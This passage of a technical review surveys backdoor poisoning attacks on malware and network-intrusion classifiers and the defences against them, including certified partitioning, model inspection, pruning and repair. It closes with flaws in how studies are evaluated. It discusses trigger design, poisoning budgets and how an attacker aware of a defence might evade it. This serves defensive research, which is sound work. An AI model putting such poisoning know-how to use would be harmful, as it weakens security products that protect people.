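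PECAN avoids the randomness by dividing the training data into separate parts, an idea from an earlier defence called Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). Zhang and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Assign each training sample to one part by a fixed rule, and train a neural network on each part. A file that the attacker adds can affect only one network.
2. For the file under test, check whether each network would give the same answer after any change of up to s features. A network abstains if the check cannot prove this.
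3. Count the votes and calculate how many networks the attacker would have to corrupt to change the result.

DPA alone does not stop backdoors because it has no second step. It assumes that the attacker cannot alter the file under test, so a trigger that also works as ordinary evasion could fool even the networks trained on clean parts of the training data.

Let N₁ be the number of networks that vote for the winning label, N₂ the number that vote for the other label and N₃ the number that abstain. The certified radius is

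r = (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the other label and 0 otherwise. The method counts abstentions as votes against the winner, because the trigger might turn them. It divides by two because each corrupted network takes one vote from the winner and gives one to its rival.

Suppose 80 of 100 networks vote "malicious", 8 vote "benign" and 12 abstain, and a tie counts as malicious. The radius is (80 − 8 − 12) / 2 = 30. If the attacker adds 30 poisoned files and each corrupts a different network, 50 votes for "malicious" remain, and "benign" gets at most 8 + 12 + 30 = 50. The file is still classified as malicious, but one more poisoned file could change the result. Altering an existing training file counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

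### Why the guarantees are too small for most attacks

The formula also limits the radius to half the number of parts, even if all networks agree. To certify a prediction against 6,000 poisoned programs, the 1% budget in most of the EMBER experiments, a company would need at least 12,000 parts with 50 programs in each. A classifier trained on 50 programs would be of little use. Protection against 30 poisoned programs would need at least 60 parts with 10,000 programs in each, which is much more realistic.

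In practice, the networks disagree, so the guarantee is much smaller than the limit. Severi and colleagues give an example from the image dataset CIFAR-10, where the limit with 250 parts is 125, but DPA could certify half the images against only nine added or deleted training samples. They also note that malicious samples are often scarce in security data, so dividing them among hundreds of parts leaves each model with very few.

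A company with more data could make more parts. With 100 million training files, each of 12,000 parts would contain over 8,000 files, enough to train a useful model, if the company can afford to train that many models. The value of the guarantee would then depend on whether an attacker needs more poisoned files as the training set grows, which the attack experiments have not established. If 6,000 poisoned files are still enough, the guarantee might cover them. If the attacker needs to poison 1% of the data, that is a million files, and the company would need two million parts with 50 files each.

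The certificate also assumes a limit, s, on the number of features the trigger changes. With s = 3, for example, it does not cover a trigger that changes eight features. In real files, s would also have to count any features that change as a side effect of each alteration. A higher s makes it harder to prove that a network would keep its answer, which leads to more abstentions and a smaller radius.

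A certified defence can still stop attacks that exceed its guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN against the explanation-guided attack from the malware study, and the average ASR fell from 66.37% to 2.19%. Existing defences without certificates failed against the same attack even when it poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. This result covers only one type of attack, so an attacker who designs a trigger to defeat PECAN could do better on any file without a sufficient certificate. If the product blocks all such files, it will stop many harmless programs, and if it relies on the majority vote, the customer no longer has the guarantee's protection.

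## Defences that inspect or repair a trained model

A company that buys a finished detector has no training data to clean, and one that trains its own may have had to delete the data under privacy or retention rules. Both still have the model, but most methods for inspecting or repairing it also need a small set of trusted clean data.

The defender can inspect the model to decide whether it contains a backdoor, or try to repair it without first establishing whether it does.

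### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, proposed MNTD, the strongest of the detectors that Yang and colleagues later ran against Jigsaw Puzzle. The defender builds it in four steps:

1. Train many "shadow models" on clean data for the same task as the suspect model. Half of them stay clean, and each of the others gets its own randomly generated backdoor.
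2. Send the same few inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and record the outputs.
3. Train a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these outputs. During this training, adjust the queries too, so that the outputs reveal as much as possible.
4. Send the final queries to the suspect model and classify it by its answers.

With Xu and colleagues' detection method, the defender needs neither the suspect model's parameters nor its training data. The method makes no assumption about labels because the attacker is allowed full control over training. With ten queries and a clean set 2% the size of the suspect model's training set, it achieved an average AUC of 0.97 across image, speech, text and tabular tasks. A version that picks part of the detector at random each time it runs kept an AUC of around 0.90 against attackers who knew the system.

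MNTD depends on training with backdoors that resemble the real one. For their Android malware classifier, Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models, then tested MNTD on 512 new models, half of which contained a universal backdoor. The detector's AUC was 0.960, but fell to 0.836 when its queries were left at random values. The shadow triggers and the real trigger both came from the features that most strongly indicate a benign app, which helped the detector. The Jigsaw Puzzle attack is not confined to those features, so the researchers drew the shadow triggers for that test from all 10,000 features, and MNTD did little better than guessing.

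### Searching for an unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that moves inputs from all other classes into that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut into the attacker's chosen class, so the change for that class should be much smaller than the changes for the others. The search uses the model's parameters and some clean inputs.

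The method decides whether a change is "much smaller" by comparing it with the median across all classes. If nine of a model's ten classes need changes of about 50 features and the tenth needs eight, the tenth clearly stands out. If a model has only two classes, which need changes of 20 and 60 features, the median is 40 and both are 20 away from it. Any two numbers are equally far from their median, so neither class can be an outlier.

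Comparing the two sizes directly does not solve the problem, because even in a clean model, turning malware into "benign" may take a larger or smaller change than the reverse. Severi and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse needs more finely divided labels than "benign" and "malicious", and Xu and colleagues list two-class models among those it cannot handle. Yang and colleagues still tested it on their two-class Android model, where it could not tell clean and backdoored models apart. Their attack was also a hard case for the method because a selective trigger does not move every malicious file to "benign".

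### Making the model forget

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a way to repair a model without finding the trigger. The defender first fine-tunes the model (continues its training) on clean samples with deliberately wrong labels, which makes it forget both its ordinary task and the backdoor. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled clean samples then restores the ordinary task but not the backdoor. On three image datasets, the method worked with clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the first step and 10% for the second.

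Severi and colleagues adapted it to a neural network that they had trained on CTU-13 botnet traffic and backdoored with a clean-label attack. A clean set of 1% of the training data was not enough to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30. With 10%, it fell further, but the attack still sometimes succeeded.

Having only two classes may again have contributed to the problem. An image of a cat can get any of several wrong labels, so training on randomly chosen ones destroys the model's ability to tell classes apart. But the wrong label for a malicious connection is always "benign", so the model may learn to swap the two labels while still separating the classes. Severi and colleagues say they had to re-implement the method for two classes, but they did not test whether the number of classes explains the weaker result.

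### How PBP repairs a malware classifier

Nguyen and colleagues designed PBP for malware classifiers. They assume the defender has a suspect neural network from an untrusted source, can read and change its parameters, and has a small clean dataset with samples from both classes. The defender does not know the trigger, the poisoning rate or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The method relies on the observation that a trigger changes the outputs of certain neurons, and that the change grows from layer to layer until the network answers "benign". The defender tries to find these neurons without having any triggered files:

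1. Train a new network on the clean set. Besides classifying files correctly, it has to match the average and variance of each neuron's output in the suspect network. The suspect network stores these statistics in its batch normalisation layers, which computed them from clean and poisoned samples together.
2. Mark the neurons with the largest gradients during this training, by default the top 5%. Treat the neurons in the same positions in the suspect network as probable backdoor neurons, and discard the new network.
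3. Add random noise to the suspect network's parameters, so that fine-tuning has to change them substantially.
4. Fine-tune the suspect network on the clean set, alternating between ordinary updates and updates that are reversed for the marked neurons.

If w is a parameter, g the gradient of the classification error and η the learning rate, the two kinds of update are:

- ordinary: w ← w − η × g
- reversed, for marked neurons only: w ← w + η × g

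The ordinary update reduces the error, so reversing it increases the error. Reversing every update for these neurons would damage the network's normal performance, because those neurons also help to classify ordinary files. Nguyen and colleagues prove, using an approximation, that the updates shrink towards zero if the learning rate is low enough, but they do not prove that the backdoor disappears.

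### PBP's results on Windows programs and Android apps

The researchers tested two clean-label attacks, both of which changed only feature vectors. They used the combined trigger from the 2020 malware study on EMBER, and a selective trigger for the Kuguo family on the Android data from the Jigsaw Puzzle study. The clean set was 10% of the training data, or about 60,000 Windows programs and 10,000 Android apps. All results are percentages.

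| Data | Poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5 | 99.2 | 17.8 | 99.0 | 96.6 |
| EMBER | 1 | 98.8 | 15.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| EMBER | 2 | 99.4 | 17.8 | 99.0 | 96.6 |
| EMBER | 5 | 99.4 | 17.6 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| Android | 0.5 | 82.9 | 3.8 | 98.5 | 96.8 |
| Android | 1 | 99.9 | 13.3 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Android | 2 | 99.5 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
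| Android | 5 | 99.7 | 0.9 | 98.6 | 96.9 |

The EMBER figures overstate the backdoor effect that PBP had to remove. A clean network already classified 70.2% of the triggered malware as benign, so most of the measured attack success was ordinary evasion. The repaired network missed far less of this malware than the clean one did, so PBP must have done more than undo the poisoning. It probably also made the network more likely to classify files as malicious. The Android test does not have this problem, because the clean network's attack success rate was only 0.01%.

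Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to additional false positives, but they do not report the FPR. Half of EMBER's test programs are benign, so if all the additional errors were false positives, the FPR rose by about five percentage points, or 50,000 more false alarms per million benign files. On the Android data, where about 90% of apps are benign, the same calculation gives about two points. Either increase would be far too large for a product that limits its FPR to 0.1%, and raising the threshold to compensate would weaken the defence.

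PBP also worked on Android with much less clean data, but accuracy fell. The table shows the range of results across the four poisoning rates.

| Clean set, share of training data | ASR after (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 1,000 apps) | 0.7–4.0 | 91.3–95.7 |
| 2% | 0.2–18.4 | 93.6–96.5 |
| 5% | 8.2–14.9 | 96.3–96.5 |
| 10% | 0.9–13.3 | 96.6–96.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, a 1% clean set is enough to reduce the ASR from 100% to almost zero. At the lowest poisoning rate, however, that repair left the model with an accuracy of 91.3%, barely above the roughly 90% it would get by calling every app benign. In the tests with a 10% clean set, training the repaired network on that set for another 20 rounds raised accuracy to 97.5–98.2% and kept the ASR at 8.3% or less.

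The composition of the clean set matters as well as its size. When its malware came from only three families, the ASR stayed at 100%, but with about 30 families it fell to 0.6%. When the set contained only one malicious app for every 100 benign ones, the ASR was still 49%, compared with 0.1% at four per 100. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting samples from public repositories. Three of the four they name are malware collections, which would provide the necessary variety of families. Finding benign files without a trigger is harder, because a clean-label attacker poisons benign files.

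Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data had no effect on either attack. The clean set contains no triggered malware, so the network makes no errors that would make it unlearn the trigger. One earlier method, which pushes the final layer's weights away from their original values, reduced the Android attack success rate to 0.01% at a poisoning rate of 2% and to 1.9% at 5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the attack success rate was still 81% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99% at 1%, so a defender who does not know the poisoning rate could not rely on this method.

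So Jigsaw Puzzle was hard to detect but comparatively easy to remove. However, Nguyen and colleagues tested only one family and did not test an attacker who knows about PBP.

### Pruning neurons and decision trees

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues had already tested repairs on traffic classifiers. They assumed that a security company sells a trained model and may have planted the backdoor itself, so the attacker controls the labels as well as the data. Their trigger slightly varied the time-to-live (TTL) value, a counter in every internet packet that limits how many routers may forward it. This value normally stays constant within a connection. The researchers trained neural networks and random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, on two public datasets of over two million connections each. The backdoor worked on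 at least 99.8% of triggered attacks.

They first tried to find the backdoor by plotting how the model's output depends on one feature. For feature i and value v, the plot shows

average of f(x with feature i set to v), over all samples x

where f(x) is the model's estimate that x is an attack. The neural network's curve dropped sharply at a particular small variation in TTL, although this feature should hardly matter. A defender can draw such a plot for any kind of model. The average TTL also had a strange effect on the output, but only because the datasets' creators had generated attack and normal traffic with different TTL values. An odd curve can therefore point to a flaw in the data instead of a backdoor.

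Bachl and colleagues tried to repair the neural networks by pruning the neurons that were least active on clean data, on the assumption that some neurons respond only to the trigger. This did not remove the backdoor, even with a clean set a quarter the size of the training set. Most neurons turned out to be used for both ordinary and triggered traffic. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor slightly but took longer than training a new network. Combining pruning with fine-tuning had a noticeable effect only when they pruned the first layer, and they did not consider the combination reliable.

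Pruning worked better on random forests. Each decision tree in the forest routes a connection through a series of branches to a leaf, which assigns its class. Leaves that no clean connection reaches may exist only for the trigger, so the defender removes the least used leaves first. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, this brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, even with a clean set of only about 0.25% of the training data. On the other dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of triggered attacks still went undetected, probably because some normal connections also vary in TTL and share leaves with the triggered ones.

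After Bachl and colleagues pruned 90% of the forest's leaves, its accuracy on UNSW-NB15 was still above 99%. That accuracy does not show that the forest detected attacks as well as before, because the unpruned forest also had an accuracy of 99% while missing 15% of attacks. They recommend that sellers supply a clean dataset with the model, but a dishonest seller could include connections that contain the trigger, which would make the backdoor's leaves look used.

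### Cutting the paths that a trigger uses

Neuron pruning and PBP both depend on guessing which neurons respond to the trigger. A defender who has some triggered samples can observe this directly. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples without knowing in advance which samples contain the trigger. The defender needs the model and data that include the trigger, such as the training set, but no trusted clean set.

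The method applies to networks whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Once it is clear which neurons are off for a given input, the rest of the network is just a linear formula. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b:

output = 3 × max(0, a − b) − 2 × max(0, b − 4)

For a = 5 and b = 1, the second neuron is off, and the output is 3a − 3b = 12. Input a contributes 15 and b contributes −3. The active paths are the connections that lead to the output through active neurons.

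The defender computes how much each feature contributes to the model's decision for every connection classified as benign, then clusters connections with similar contributions. Triggered connections should form their own cluster, because the same few features determine their classification. An analyst compares each cluster with the largest one and checks whether the features that differ most have suspicious values. The defender can then remove the backdoor without retraining by setting to zero the weights that connect the trigger features to the first layer along paths the suspicious cluster often uses.

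Høyheim and colleagues tested this on about 1.9 million records of simulated network traffic, about 60,000 of them malicious. They added a trigger to 1% of the records, half of them malicious, and relabelled that half as benign. Someone who publishes a dataset or works for a labelling service could carry out this kind of dirty-label attack. The trigger was an unusual maximum TTL in the first test, and an unusual maximum and minimum TTL in the second.

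| | One feature, before | One feature, after | Two features, before | Two features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered attacks detected | 5.2% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Ordinary attacks detected | 91.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| FPR on ordinary traffic | 0.52% | 0.50% | 0.43% | 0.29% |

The repair removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect without raising the FPR on ordinary traffic. This is a better result than PBP's, but the problem was much easier because the trigger values never occurred in the original data, so listing the TTL values would have exposed them. The reported detection rates all match multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test included only about 231 malicious records.

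The clusters were less distinct with two trigger features than with one, and a trigger made of many common values might not form a cluster at all. Høyheim and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature the model relies on too heavily for innocent reasons, so the analyst needs to know the network well.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean baseline

A defender can compare a suspect model with a clean model of the same kind. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) make this comparison separately for each feature in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with over 80 features per connection, and a neural network that distinguishes normal traffic from several kinds of attack.

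Spelter and colleagues say that poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or ten connections in every million, is enough for their own backdoors. This holds only for some features, especially those that measure the time between packets. In one series of tests on brute-force attacks, the ASR was 28% with 0.001% of the data poisoned, 79% with 0.002% and 100% with 0.005%. The attacker has limited control over the training data, but Spelter and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker also changes the labels. If the attacker does, such low rates would be less surprising, since dirty-label attacks generally need fewer samples. They also altered feature values directly, whereas an attacker who lengthened a real connection would change its packets per second too.

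To find the trigger, the defender changes one feature at a time and looks for the smallest change that makes the model classify at least a set share of attacks, such as 80%, as benign. The defender can add an amount to the feature, set it to a fixed value or copy values from benign traffic. This search alone is not enough, because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of packets from the server, that feature ranked only 21st.

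The defender therefore trains a baseline network of the same design on a small trusted set, using distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour. They run the search on both networks and compare the results. For each feature, let d be the difference between the smallest changes required and a the difference between the highest ASRs, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. The feature's score is:

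score = (d + a + √(d² + a²)) / 3

When connection duration was the trigger, it had the largest difference in required change, so d = 1. Its ASR differed by 0.1625, compared with a maximum of 0.185 for any feature, so a = 0.88. Its score was 1.07, and the next feature scored 0.67. The packet rate that had ranked 21st also moved to first place. In a third test, the true trigger feature scored 0.89 and came second to an untouched feature that scored 0.91, so an analyst would have to check several candidates.

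This comparison avoids Neural Cleanse's difficulty with two classes because the defender compares the same feature in two models rather than one class with another. It may still miss triggers that work only when many features change together, like those used against malware classifiers.

Once the defender knows the trigger, they can search for it in the training data, if they have that data, or prune the neurons that respond to it most and then fine-tune the network on clean data. In Spelter and colleagues' tests on brute-force attacks, pruning and fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 3% or less at four of five poisoning rates. At 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor always worked, the ASR was still 26% after the repair, and they do not explain why. Bachl and colleagues had little success with a similar repair, perhaps because they did not know the trigger and chose neurons by how rarely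 clean traffic activated them. Spelter and colleagues say that the repair preserved normal performance, but they give no FPR and tested only one dataset and one type of network.

### Which methods work on decision trees

Most of these methods do not apply to the sets of decision trees that many security products use.

| Method | Data the defender needs | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Small clean set | Neural networks |
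| Neural Cleanse | Small clean set | Neural networks |
| Selective amnesia | Clean set, more than 5% of the training data on CTU-13 | Neural networks |
| PBP | Clean set, 1–10% of the training data | Neural networks with batch normalisation |
| Plots of single features | Representative samples | Any |
| Leaf pruning | Small clean set | Random forests |
| Active paths | Data containing the trigger | Neural networks with piecewise-linear neurons |
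| Comparison with a baseline | Small clean set | Tested on neural networks; the search could work on any model |

MNTD could in principle classify tree models by their outputs on fixed queries, but adjusting the queries requires gradients, which trees do not provide. The single-feature search by Spelter and colleagues needs only the model's outputs, so a defender could run it on trees and train a clean set of trees as the baseline. The pruning step that follows the search, however, requires a neural network.

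Leaf pruning is the only repair here that researchers tested on trees, and they tested it on random forests. The EMBER classifier and many other malware detectors use gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Removing a leaf from a random forest changes one vote among many, but removing one from a boosted model removes a correction that later trees rely on. These studies did not test whether pruning would remove a backdoor from a boosted model at an acceptable FPR.

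## How threat-model choices change evaluation results

The eight studies below differ in most of their assumptions, so they rarely measure the same thing. Poisoning budgets are given as shares of the training data.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Access | Sets labels | Knows features | Budget | Defender has | Reports FPR | Alters real files or traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, malware | Any malware | Adds benign files | No | Yes | 0.25–4% | Poisoned data, small clean set | For attacks, not defences | PDFs and a sample of programs |
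| Severi and colleagues, network | Botnet traffic | Adds benign traffic | No | Yes | 0.1–10% | Clean tenth of the data | No, F1 only | Recorded connections |
| Severi and colleagues, mitigation | Any malware, botnet traffic | Adds benign samples | No | Yes | 0.1–5% | Poisoned data, no clean set | Yes | Recorded connections |
| Yang and colleagues | One family | Adds benign apps | No | Yes | Mainly 0.1% | Depends on the detector | Only for triggered apps | Some triggers limited to insertable code |
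| *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* | Any malware | Adds benign vectors | No | Yes | 1% | Poisoned data | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Any malware, one family | Supplies the model | Not in the tests | Yes | 0.5–5% | Model, clean set | No | No |
| Høyheim and colleagues | Any attack traffic | Publishes or labels data | Yes | Yes | 1% | Model, data with the trigger | Yes | No |
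| Spelter and colleagues | Chosen kinds of attack | Some training data | Not specified | Yes | From 0.001% | Model, small clean set | No | No |

Nguyen and colleagues assume a supplier who could have controlled all the training, but the attacks in their tests only add correctly labelled samples. The tests therefore do not show whether the repair works against a dishonest supplier.

Reporting F1 instead of the false-positive rate can hide a large rise in false positives. In the network study, the clean decision trees had a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.925 on botnet traffic, so for every 1,000 malicious data points they detected 925 and produced about four false positives. Severi and colleagues report that poisoning changed the F1 score by less than 0.037 on average. If false positives alone caused a drop of that size, they would rise from about four to about 81. Missed attacks could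 equally cause the drop, and readers cannot tell which happened from the F1 score alone.

### What counts as a successful attack

Studies also define the attack success rate differently. The malware, network and Jigsaw Puzzle studies count only malware that a clean model detects before the attacker adds the trigger. Chathoth and Lee count all triggered malicious samples, as do Xin and colleagues. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* counts triggered malware that the clean model detects and the backdoored model calls benign, but does not specify whether the clean model receives the file with or without the trigger.

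That detail matters because a trigger can fool a model that nobody has poisoned. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious files, and a clean model F detects 950 of them. An evaluator adds the trigger to every file and runs both F and the backdoored model F_b on the results. For the 950 files, the outcome is:

| | F_b: malicious | F_b: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: malicious, with the trigger | 180 | 520 | 700 |
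| F: benign, with the trigger | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| Total | 190 | 760 | 950 |

Suppose also that the other 50 files pass both models. The same experiment then gives several different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All triggered malware that passes F_b | (760 + 50) / 1,000 | 81% |
| ASR over malware that F detects without the trigger | 760 / 950 | 80% |
| The same malware passing the clean model with the trigger | 250 / 950 | 26.3% |
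| Increase caused by poisoning | (760 − 250) / 950 | 53.7 percentage points |
| ASR over malware that F detects even with the trigger | 520 / 700 | 74.3% |

The usual ASR of 80% includes 240 files that would have passed without the backdoor. Excluding the 50 files that F missed at the start does not correct this. The evaluator has to run the triggered files through an unpoisoned model trained on the same data with the same settings, with its threshold set to the same FPR. Training several unpoisoned models also helps, because retraining alone changes the verdict on some borderline files.

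In the mitigation study, Severi and colleagues say that the generated trigger from the network study strongly pushes the neural network towards the wrong answer even without poisoning, so they excluded this combination of trigger and model from their tests. The ASR of over 70% that the network study reports for the same combination therefore includes an unknown amount of ordinary evasion.

The clean model's ASR is also a baseline for judging a defence. In the example, a defence that removed the backdoor completely would still leave an ASR of 26.3%. The mitigation study may show a similar effect. After filtering by the change in loss, the ASR of the independent triggers on EMBER was between 5.6% and 7.0% at every poisoning rate. Because the remaining ASR hardly depends on the amount of poison, it could be due to evasion rather than a surviving backdoor, but the study doesn't report the clean-model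 ASR needed to settle this.

For network traffic, results also depend on the unit used to count success. The network study counts 30-second data points, but an infected laptop may produce many of these in a day, and one alert may be enough to expose it. If each malicious data point has a 95% chance of evading detection and the outcomes are independent, the chance that 20 all evade it is 0.95^20, or 36%. If each has a 70% chance, it is less than 0.1%. Real outcomes are probably not independent, since they share the same trigger and model, so an evaluator should measure success over complete infections directly.

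### Why one attack family succeeds 97% or 34% of the time

In the malware study, Severi and colleagues report an ASR above 97% from poisoning 1% of EMBER. In the mitigation study, attacks of the same family at the same poisoning rate have an ASR of about 34% before any defence. Both results are for decision trees. The next table compares them with other results at a 1% poisoning rate, including those for randomly chosen benign files in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. Where a cell gives two independent figures, the first is for rare values and the second is for common values that lean to neither class.

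| Experiment | Training programs | Features in the trigger | ASR, independent triggers | ASR, combined trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware study, any feature | 600,000 | 8 | 85.1%, 97.2% | 76.3% |
| Malware study, changeable features | 600,000 | 17 | 40.7%, 44.2% | 16.8% |
| Mitigation study | 60,000 | Not stated | 34.3% on average | 9.1% |
| *Trigger Value Selection*, EMBER 2018 edition | 120,000 | 17 | 77.7%, 69.7% | 46.9% |
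| *Trigger Value Selection*, EMBER2024 | 208,000 | 19 | 15.7%, 15.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the gap comes from which features the attacker may change. In the malware study, limiting the attacker to 17 changeable features lowered the ASR from 97.2% to 44.2% for common neutral values, with the same training data and number of poisoned files. Trigger size cannot explain the drop, because a trigger of 16 freely chosen features had an ASR of 99.98%.

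The mitigation study probably used the limited attack as well. It does not state the size of its malware trigger, but its appendix lists the same 17 features for the malware task. If it did use the limited attack, its 34.3% should be compared with the malware study's average of about 42%, which leaves a gap of only about eight percentage points to explain.

The training sets differ by a factor of ten, so a 1% poisoning rate means 6,000 poisoned programs in one study and 600 in the other. The mitigation study also ran each attack only twice. Either of these could explain a gap of eight points. The malware study's figures for limited attackers vary by more than eight points, since an attacker who could only query the model reached about 55%.

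A smaller training set does not reliably weaken the attack. The same kind of trigger was far more successful with 120,000 programs from EMBER's 2018 edition than with 600,000 from the first edition. However, the editions contain different programs and slightly different features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training-set size.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to keep the trigger and the programs fixed and vary one thing at a time. They could put 600 or 6,000 poisoned programs into training sets of 60,000 and 600,000, and repeat each of the four combinations many times. The results would show whether the ASR depends on the number of poisoned programs or on their percentage.

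The 97% figure is a useful worst case because the attacker can give any feature any value that occurs in benign files. An attacker who must upload working programs is closer to the second row of the table. A defence tested only against the limited attack at a 1% rate has less to remove, so a low ASR afterwards is weaker evidence that the defence works. The mitigation study partly avoids this problem by also testing a 4% rate, where the undefended ASR was 98.7%.

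### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in the mitigation study were published before the defence, so their designers could not have planned for it. Severi and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the defence could mix influential features with unimportant ones, making the poisoned samples less likely to cluster in the few features that the defender examines. Severi and colleagues expect that this mixing would also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker could trade success for a lower risk of discovery, but they did not test this.

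In the malware study, cutting the trigger from 16 influential features to eight lowered the ASR only from 99.98% to 97.2%. An attacker who can change any feature could replace half of a 16-feature trigger with unimportant features and perhaps lose only a few percentage points of ASR. An attacker limited to 17 changeable features can spare far fewer.

Among the defences described earlier, MNTD and the merging of rare feature values have been tested against attackers who knew about them, and both still hindered those attackers. A certified defence does not need such a test for files and budgets within its guarantee.

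Jigsaw Puzzle is a less demanding test of MNTD than it may seem, because Yang and colleagues designed the trigger to be selective but did not adjust it to the detector's output. An attacker who ran MNTD and kept the triggers it missed might do better still. Yang and colleagues instead gave the defender extra knowledge, and left attacks on their own proposed countermeasures to future work.

A fair adaptive test gives the attacker the defence's code and settings, similar data to practise on, and enough computing power to run the defence repeatedly. It withholds the random seeds and the defender's private files, which a real attacker would not have. The attacker must also stay within the original budget and make only changes that work in real files.

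The test should then target each assumption of the defence. The staged defence in the mitigation study treats the largest cluster as clean, and that cluster usually holds at least half of the training set. Its evaluation should therefore include poisoned files that fall in that cluster. It should also include poisoned files on which a clean model has a low loss, since these would join the clean set early.

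Averaging over several attacks makes a defence look better than it is. The mitigation study averages results over two ways of choosing trigger values, but an attacker who can test both beforehand would use whichever works better. Researchers should report both the highest and the average attack success rate (ASR) after the defence is applied.

The defender's settings need similar care. Severi and colleagues chose to stop adding clusters at 80% because this worked well in their experiments. A real defender cannot choose a cut-off this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. Researchers could choose the settings on one dataset or attack and test them on another.

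### Time order and class ratios

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) describes ten common pitfalls and reports at least three in each of the 30 papers it reviewed from leading security conferences. One pitfall is data snooping, where an experiment uses information that would not be available in practice. Examples include choosing a defence's settings by their effect on the attack success rate and training on files newer than the test files.

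Pendlebury, Pierazzi, Cavallaro and colleagues (2019) showed in *TESSERACT* that such mistakes in time order can greatly inflate the measured performance of Android malware classifiers. All three also worked with Yang and colleagues on *Jigsaw Puzzle*, which nevertheless splits its apps at random, with 67% for training and 33% for testing, so that changes in malware and benign apps over time would not obscure the effect of the backdoor.

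A random split is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn a trigger, but it cannot test whether the attack works on newer malware. It may overstate the attack's success, because newer malware may have traits that outweigh the trigger. It may also understate it, because a classifier is less certain about unfamiliar files, so a trigger may need to change their scores only slightly. The additional test on malware from 2017 to 2020 addresses part of the question of whether the attack works on newer malware, but only for an unchanged classifier.

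The network study trains on two captures and tests on a third, but the attacker also designs the trigger on data from the third. If the third capture is the latest, the attacker uses traffic recorded after the training data. Even if it is not, the attacker's data comes from the same period as the test data, which may make the trigger fit the test data unusually well. A stricter test would limit the attacker to data captured before the end of the training period.

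The F1 score also depends on the ratio of benign to malicious files in the test set. Half of EMBER's test set is malicious, and after filtering, the models in the mitigation study had F1 scores of about 98% on it. A model with an F1 score of 98.2% and an FPR of 2.03% on this set detects about 98.4% of malware. If there were 1,000 benign files for every malicious one, the same model's F1 score would be about 9%, because false positives would far outnumber detections. The ASR and FPR do not depend on this ratio, so they carry over better to a real product.

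The ratio of benign to malicious programs in the training data can affect the attack itself. In a training set of 600,000 programs, 6,000 poisoned ones are 2% of the benign class if the classes are equal, but 1.1% if nine in ten programs are benign. The training set with more benign programs also contains only 60,000 malicious programs instead of 300,000, so fewer files contradict the link between the trigger and the benign class. These changes could partly cancel out, and measuring their combined effect would require an experiment that varies the ratio.

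Discarding difficult files has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues removed apps that one to three antivirus products had flagged, because their labels were uncertain. A deployed classifier still has to handle such apps, and they are likely to lie near the decision boundary, where a small change in the model can reverse the classification.

### Flawed datasets and weak yardsticks

Intrusion datasets often contain attacks generated with a few tools on a few machines, which can leave accidental differences between attack and normal traffic. Bachl and colleagues found such a difference in the TTL values of their datasets. If a classifier relies on a difference like this, an attacker can build a trigger from the same feature and get a high attack success rate. That result reflects how the dataset was made and may not hold on a real network.

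*Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in how CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 group packets into connections and label them. Bachl and colleagues used the 2017 dataset, and Spelter and colleagues used the 2018 dataset. The network study also used traffic from the 2018 dataset, but it computed its own connection logs from the packets with Zeek, so it avoids errors in the published connection features. Wrong labels could still affect it. Its clean models had F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.995 on this traffic, compared with 0.959 and 0.927 on CTU-13. The higher scores are a reason to check which features the models use, though they do not prove that the dataset is flawed.

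Some tests of stealth are also too easy for the attacker to pass. In the network study, Severi and colleagues compare the clean and poisoned training sets using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They conclude that the attacks are stealthy because the distances were below 0.24, the distance between benign training and test traffic. But most of a poisoned training set is still clean. If poisoned connections made up 1% of it, the distance could not exceed about 0.07, even if they looked nothing like normal traffic. Their actual share may be higher, because each poisoned data point can contain many added connections. A better test would compare only the poisoned connections with normal ones.

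### Few repetitions and wide spreads

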